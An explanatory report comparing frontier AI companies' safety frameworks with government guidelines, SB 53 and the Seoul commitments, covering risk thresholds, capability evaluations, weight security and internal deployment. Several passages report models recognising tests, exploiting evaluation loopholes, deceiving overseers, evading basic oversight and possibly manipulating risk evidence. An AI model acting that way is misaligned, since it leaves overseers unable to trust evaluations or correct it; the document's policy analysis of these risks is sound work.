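# How AI companies' own safety frameworks compare with government guidelines

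## What company safety frameworks are and where they came from

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The companies that publish them are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents usually center on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it continues to develop or release the model.

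The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes safety frameworks as documents on how companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores the documents, refers more narrowly to "catastrophic risks". That wording fits the contents better, because most frameworks leave out bias, copyright, privacy and ordinary wrong answers, however much trouble those cause.

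Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, before any law required them. Governments have since issued guidelines, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legally required. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary.

### The risks the frameworks address

Companies define "severe" harm very differently. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's August 2025 framework sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gives no number. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets it at the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of large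 AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists these definitions side by side. OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's, so two developers can both promise to prevent severe harm but mean quite different events.

The frameworks differ less on where the harm might come from. METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

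With biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a model could coach someone with basic training through work that used to need an expert, or help an expert design a new weapon. Several companies widen the category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. With cyberattacks, the fear is that a model could automate break-ins, for instance against power or water systems. In both cases, the model would make someone who intends harm more capable.

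Automated AI research is a less direct danger. A model that can do the work of an expert AI researcher could speed up the development of its successors. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train more capable systems with little or no human work. Dangerous abilities could emerge faster than the company can test for them, even if nobody intends harm.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Some companies look for autonomous replication, where a model copies itself across servers and earns money to keep itself running. Others look for deception, where a model appears to share its developer's aims when observed but secretly pursues different ones. Early frameworks covered loss of control less often than weapons or hacking. For example, the Meta framework that METR examined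 in 2025 covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Meta added loss of control in a new document in April 2026.

### Company frameworks, government guidelines and laws

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a company framework. Anthropic chose to write it, decides what goes into it and has revised it many times.

A government guideline is official advice or a commitment that a company can ignore without legal penalty. One example is the reporting scheme of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which dates from February 2025. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers in full. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted substantive answers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries,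 have not submitted any.

By contrast, SB 53 legally requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models.

Some instruments fall between these types. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is not legally binding, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic now publishes two frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the new legal duties. In the older policy, "catastrophic risk" means something far more extreme (existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems) than the statute's threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

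Even under SB 53, companies write their own frameworks. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, including thresholds, and the developer decides what to say about each. Comparing company frameworks with government rules therefore partly means comparing documents with the instructions for writing them.

### The stages of a model's life

Frameworks require companies to act at particular moments, so the order of events matters. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, so companies worry about theft long before they have a product to sell.

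Testing starts during training and continues after it. The company then deploys the model internally, often well before the public hears of it, and its own staff and systems use it, for example to write software or help with research. At release, outsiders get access, either through a service that the company runs or, with an open-weight model, by downloading the weights. A company can change or withdraw a service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. After release, the company carries out post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how people use the model and how the model behaves, and responding to misuse or failure.

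In practice, these stages overlap. Companies keep training models that they already use internally, and the frameworks typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment.

Most of the frameworks depend on capability evaluations, which are tests meant to find out what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. To evaluate a model for biological weapons risk, biologists might write detailed questions on steps that matter for making a weapon, and evaluators would compare the model's accuracy with that of human experts. Another method, the uplift trial, measures how much better novices do at a task when they have the model's help. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with an uplift trial, a public set of biology problems called LAB-Bench, and a test of whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen.

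Testers have to work to bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a question, or lacks a tool it would have in real use, can look harmless when it isn't. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain a commitment to elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has.

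### From voluntary promises to published frameworks

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments on AI. The law firm Freshfields describes them as principles that the White House championed and several major technology companies signed.

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in time for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names these three companies as having released detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments.

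At the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

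The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024 with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured from sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sets out the terms. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would state the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and would take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. If it could not keep a risk below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model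 or system at all".

That last promise is strong, but each company would define the threshold that triggers it. In effect, the governments asked the rest of the industry to do what three companies were already doing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a step toward wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Nearly all the statements in the government press release are warm, but some supporters saw the commitments as only a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected it to help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

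The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page of the pledge, records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty. By December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks, twelve of the twenty organisations had published one.

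| Company | Framework | Risks covered, as METR listed them in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
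| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control, misuse |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats, cyberattack |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use such as malware, harmful outputs such as illegal discrimination |
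| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |

The twelve frameworks differ rather a lot. Cohere and NVIDIA focus much of theirs on risks in particular uses of AI, such as discrimination. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions under which the company would halt development. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks and so has a stake in it, but it says that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

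Several of these texts are already out of date. METR's index of versions, *Published company policies*, lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the fifth version since February 2026. Microsoft revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February as well. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new texts in April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. In early June 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 version was still in force. The Future of Life Institute notes that much of this activity came as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

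### Signatories without a framework

Eight companies that signed the Seoul commitments were not among METR's twelve. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of them had published no framework as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. An earlier version of the list also included NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, before it published one.

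Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still published no safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition. The institute does not grade the other four, so their position since December 2025 is less certain. In August 2026 Z.ai had no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

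Z.ai's silence matters more than it would if the company were far behind the leaders. The non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found that it trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months. The model refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. This is one evaluation, and The Next Web reports it secondhand from TechCrunch, but it puts at least one of the missing companies close to the frontier.

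DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two other prominent Chinese developers, did not sign at Seoul and have no public framework either. For Chinese developers, the Future of Life Institute refers instead to a July 2025 Chinese pledge, under which companies should "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines".

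## How a framework turns a feared harm into a threshold and a safeguard

A company that fears someone might use its model to make a biological weapon has to turn that fear into a rule its engineers can test the model against. To do this, it has to describe how the model could contribute to the harm, decide how much ability would be too much, choose tests that would reveal that ability, and specify the safeguards required at that level. Companies differ at every step, especially in how much they decide in advance.

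METR compared twelve frameworks and sorted their contents into nine common elements. One is the capability threshold, a described level of ability that would pose a severe risk unless the company added new protection. Four more cover the response: protecting the weights against theft, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Another two cover how thoroughly the company elicits a model's abilities in testing and how often it tests. The last two are accountability and a procedure for updating the document. All twelve frameworks contain deployment safeguards, but METR found no capability thresholds in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

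### From a harm to a threshold

Most companies begin with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to make one of those paths possible, which it calls a critical capability level. Meta begins with an outcome and lists scenarios that could bring it about. In the framework that METR examined, one outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and one scenario is that small groups of such people learn to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. Meta's thresholds depend on how far the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario.

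A threshold for misuse also requires an assumption about the user's expertise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the user has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's novice has a basic background in a relevant field, while G42's has only introductory biology experience. Magic's threshold is unusually specific about what the user achieves, since a model reaches it by helping a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent.

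The company must also decide what to compare the model's help with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, it could find every time that the new one added only a little, and the total could grow very large without any single model crossing the threshold. Comparing with a fixed year prevents this. Meta's "uniquely" is looser, since Meta could conclude that its model enables nothing uniquely if a rival's model already gives the same help.

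### Tests and safeguards

Evaluators can't test a weapons threshold directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether they make a weapon, so they test parts of the work and infer the rest. They often end up with an estimate of how close the model is to the threshold. For example, METR quotes OpenAI's judgement that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

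Because models keep improving between tests, a company also needs a buffer. The first version of Anthropic's policy set it at sixfold in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with how efficiently training uses it, so that staff would spot a dangerous ability well before a model acquired it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates, explaining that the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. Anthropic (2026) also records in its log of policy updates that it had never explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer.

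Different safeguards address different parts of the threat model. Filters and account bans limit what people can do with a model through the company's own service, but they don't stop someone who has stolen the weights. OpenAI therefore requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model, because theft or internal use alone could cause harm.

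A company needs a rule for stopping if its safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks, but three of those, from Amazon, Naver and xAI, had none for halting development. Magic and NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development, and Cohere had none for either.

### The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) still linked to it as the current text on 12 November and found nothing newer than an August risk report on the company's policy page. Anthropic is considering another update, meant to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

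The main part of the policy is a table with four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

A model reaches the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers (AI systems that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. The industry-wide recommendation is to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will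 not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights.

**New kinds of chemical and biological weapons.** A model can replace scarce expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses and to give policymakers recommendations on early detection. It recommends that the industry adopt protections that would stop even well-resourced attackers, probably with security around level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

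**Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.** A model reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The most likely early case is an AI company's internal systems, because a model there could influence how the company trains its successors. Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports. The industry-wide recommendation is to make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage.

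**Automated research.** The threshold covers AI that fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. It plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and test systematically for dangerous tendencies. The industry-wide recommendation goes much further. Logs might reveal a malicious insider, but the recommendation calls for controls that would stop one. A developer should be able to argue that even an insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe.

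None of the four is a threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks that Anthropic's 2025 version covered.

Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard for known weapons and for misaligned systems, but doesn't guarantee that it will. It states no such expectation for new weapons. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is therefore greatest at the thresholds that call for the strongest protection. Reviewing version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep people safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was more sympathetic. It argued in *Anthropic’s RSP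 v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. These views are compatible, because a company can be honest about a shortfall without fixing it.

Some goals in the company plans are precise enough to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the target on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The target covered only classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

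### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic sets a numerical threshold for automated AI research. It is reached if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, so the combined "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9. Anthropic defines double the rate as two normal years of progress in one year. Because this progress compounds, the scale-up at double the rate is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

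This differs from making researchers twice as productive. Suppose AI tools did that and methods then improved at twice their usual pace, so that efficiency rose ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Computing power would still grow threefold, because more productive researchers do not by themselves supply more chips. The total would be 9 × 3 = 27, or three triplings instead of the usual two, which is one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81 without faster growth in computing power, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, three times its normal pace.

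Even the 27-fold figure is generous because, as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

Measurements at Anthropic suggest that the gap between gains in staff productivity and gains in the pace of AI progress can be large. During METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the productivity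 figure comes from informal polls and interviews and concerns a newer model than most of the benchmark scores do. The benchmark estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

To reach Anthropic's threshold, the pace of progress must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

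These conditions exclude a case that Anthropic addressed in version 3.4, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at its usual pace. AI would have doubled what the pace would have been, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as met, because a steady trend may simply continue. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

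### If-then commitments and safety arguments

The earlier design was simpler. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with an if-then commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic had worked out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that the company deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels vague until it knew more about how models would develop.

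An if-then commitment lets an outsider at least ask whether the model reached the threshold and whether the promised safeguards were in place. Anthropic changed the second question in Version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, because it had come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make and the kinds of attacker the argument should cover.

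Anthropic had been removing fixed parts of the policy since October 2024. That month's revision replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and it described the ASL-3 safeguards by what they should achieve instead of by their technical details. It also dropped a rule that evaluators use 1% of a model's computing power to elicit its abilities. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It went further in the February 2026 rewrite, giving up its unconditional promise to hold back a model until adequate safeguards existed.

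The argument about sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the newer approach. It rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's defences would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Some of the eight rest on further claims about earlier models, training methods and test results, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails. The report also claims that the threat modelling itself is sufficient, which no list of controls would require a company to defend.

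A checklist can go out of date, and a company could complete every item and still be unsafe. A company can revise an argument to cover new evidence and new kinds of attack, but someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. That is harder than checking whether a control is missing, and the people who wrote a poor argument may find it convincing. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate. Until a system for this exists, the company mostly judges its own arguments, which is why thezvi concluded that the policy's central principle is trust. GovAI found that the new Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

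Some if-then commitments remain. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and redacts so much of the public Risk Report that readers can't assess that conclusion, it must obtain an external review. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has such a model, lacks a strong argument for safety, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

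### How other companies define their thresholds

The definitions below come from the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025, before Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised theirs in 2026.

| Company | Form of the threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm. Critical: a new route with no ready precedent | High: novices can create known threats with the model's help. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one, or the model, connected to tools, can carry out the whole process without human intervention | High: safeguards before deployment, and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too |
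| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Actors with low to medium resources get help that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | Mitigation, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, with moderate, high and critical levels of risk | Outcomes range from low-skilled people with known medium-impact weapons to expert groups with new high-impact ones | At the critical level, development stops if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
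| Microsoft | Four levels described in words: low, medium, high and critical | High: meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone of medium skill with a known one. Critical: much lower barriers for low-skilled people, or help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat | The level guides decisions on mitigation and deployment |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize" | Part of a wider category of malicious use | Conditions for halting deployment, none for halting development |

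The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft rates a model critical if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to build and use a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known weapons, although by novice it means someone with some technical background. Two companies that each rate a model "high" may therefore not have found the same ability.

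Meta's approach focuses on the harm the company is trying to prevent, but it takes more inference to connect a test result to a threat scenario. With xAI's numerical approach, anyone can check whether a score is above or below the threshold, but the score matters only if the benchmark tracks the danger. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks much more heavily than most other companies.

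### Where judgement enters

Applying a threshold depends largely on how evaluators interpret its adverbs and adjectives. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly" help and OpenAI whether the help is "meaningful", but an evaluator can't tell from either word which result on a biology test is enough. Some companies openly choose such wording. Microsoft, for example, prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave it flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. That is reasonable at this stage, but it also lets the company interpret an awkward result in its own favour.

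Numerical thresholds can still be hard to apply. Anthropic worded its doubling threshold three ways between February and July 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. According to Anthropic, readers pointed out that this could mean either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified capabilities. Version 3.4 then addressed the case of a steady trend, and Anthropic conceded in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

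People can also apply the same wording to the same data and disagree. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute is hard for anyone else to settle because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

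The words "observe or expect" leave even more to judgement, because they let Anthropic declare the threshold met based on a forecast, as it did in a share filing on 10 November 2026. Relying on forecasts has an advantage, since benchmark scores describe research that has already happened and a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes its reasoning, and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or the size of the expected acceleration.

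Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can no longer show how far the model is from being dangerous. It may also fail to show that the model is dangerous, because good answers about laboratory work do not prove that a novice could do the work. According to TuttoTech, the biology tests available to Anthropic could neither rule out a high risk nor establish one. Anthropic later had the same problem with research ability. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

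Companies can replace tests that have become too easy, but this is awkward when a rule names a particular test. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it considered better, and later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also found that some evaluations that year had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't seriously underestimated its models, but its staff had to judge how much higher the scores would have been with them.

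A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because a better test may not help. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that such awareness may be more common than it believes. This problem affects safety arguments as much as if-then commitments, because both depend on test results. Anthropic recommends that developers of models that automate AI research thoroughly examine whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, because those systems may by then be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment.

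## What the frameworks require from training to monitoring after release

Suppose a company is training a model that will turn out to be very good at breaking into computer systems and able to give novices real help with known biological weapons. The company's framework may require different things at different stages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rules that apply at release. Their rules for the months before release are less extensive, and none of their frameworks specifies when a company must withdraw a model it has already released.

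The duties below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google's framework applies to Google DeepMind's models, and 3.1 was the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July 2026.

| Stage | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
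|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | No schedule | At a chosen checkpoint, if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release | Checks for new abilities after post-training |
| Protection of weights | ASL-3 security controls | A list of controls for models rated High | A recommended security level, or another that Google judges adequate |
| Internal deployment | Published analysis of unusually risky models, after the fact | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use, for High cyber ability | Review before high-risk use, for automated research and misalignment only |
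| Release | Published analysis of significantly more capable models | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Remaining risk at an acceptable level |
| Monitoring after release | Classifiers, threat intelligence and bug bounties | Examples of monitoring, no fixed list | Monitoring that can lead to a new risk assessment |
| Incident response | No section | On-call security staff and a fast track for urgent decisions | Mentioned, without a procedure |
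| Withdrawal | No rule | No trigger, though the board may reverse decisions | No rule |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe OpenAI's practices. A gap in the table therefore means that the voluntary framework lacks a rule, but the company may have one elsewhere.

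### Tests during training

Google DeepMind comes closest to a routine for deciding when to reassess a model. After a round of post-training, the later phase in which a company shapes a model's behaviour, it compares saved versions of the model with the last version it assessed in full, looking at size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. If staff find a meaningful gain that could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks, Google requires another full assessment before releasing that version. A new frontier model always needs a full assessment before its first release.

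OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment. It tests earlier, at "an appropriate checkpoint", only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. This is somewhat circular, because the company has to expect danger before it looks for it. The tests are demanding because OpenAI uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

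From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic once overran by three days, and the company found that the shorter interval led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. Version 3.4 of the policy sets no testing interval. It requires Anthropic to publish results in its Risk Reports, but those cover only models already in use, either by the public or inside the company. Anthropic presumably tests models well before then, but the policy does not specify when it must.

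### Protecting the weights

OpenAI's framework requires security practices for a model rated High, including strict limits on who can access the model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call at all hours, and outside audits. It doesn't specify how strong an attacker these practices should be able to stop.

Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on the attackers a model must be protected from, using RAND's security levels. For models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, it recommends what it calls level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could, at a similar cost, replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

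Google's security recommendation for cyberattack risks is debatable. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with hacking, but it judges that stronger security isn't worth the harm to innovation, given automated defences and society's ability to adapt. Google can also depart from its own recommendations if it considers its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If those developers have weak security, Google could use the comparison to justify weak security of its own.

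Anthropic relies on its ASL-3 controls. In October 2024, it planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, after a colleague's approval and a check with a hardware security device. It also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In the biological scenario Anthropic considered, many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely to cause this than theft, and added that few employees could steal a model. But one thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model, so the argument depends on theft being rare.

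### Use inside the company

The hypothetical model is now good enough that the company's own staff want to use it. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only before a model that reaches a misuse threshold is deployed externally, and it explicitly exempts "internal deployment or further development." Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

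Google's framework is stricter about models that might themselves misbehave. Staff must review the remaining risk and find it acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached the framework's thresholds for automated research or misalignment. The lowest of these thresholds concerns stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. For a model at that level, Google also carries out periodic risk assessments and may add safeguards such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

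OpenAI's rules depend on the type of ability. A model rated High for cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a model rated High for AI self-improvement, OpenAI specifically requires only security controls. It compares this level of ability to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. If a High model can also carry out long tasks without human direction, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential further response.

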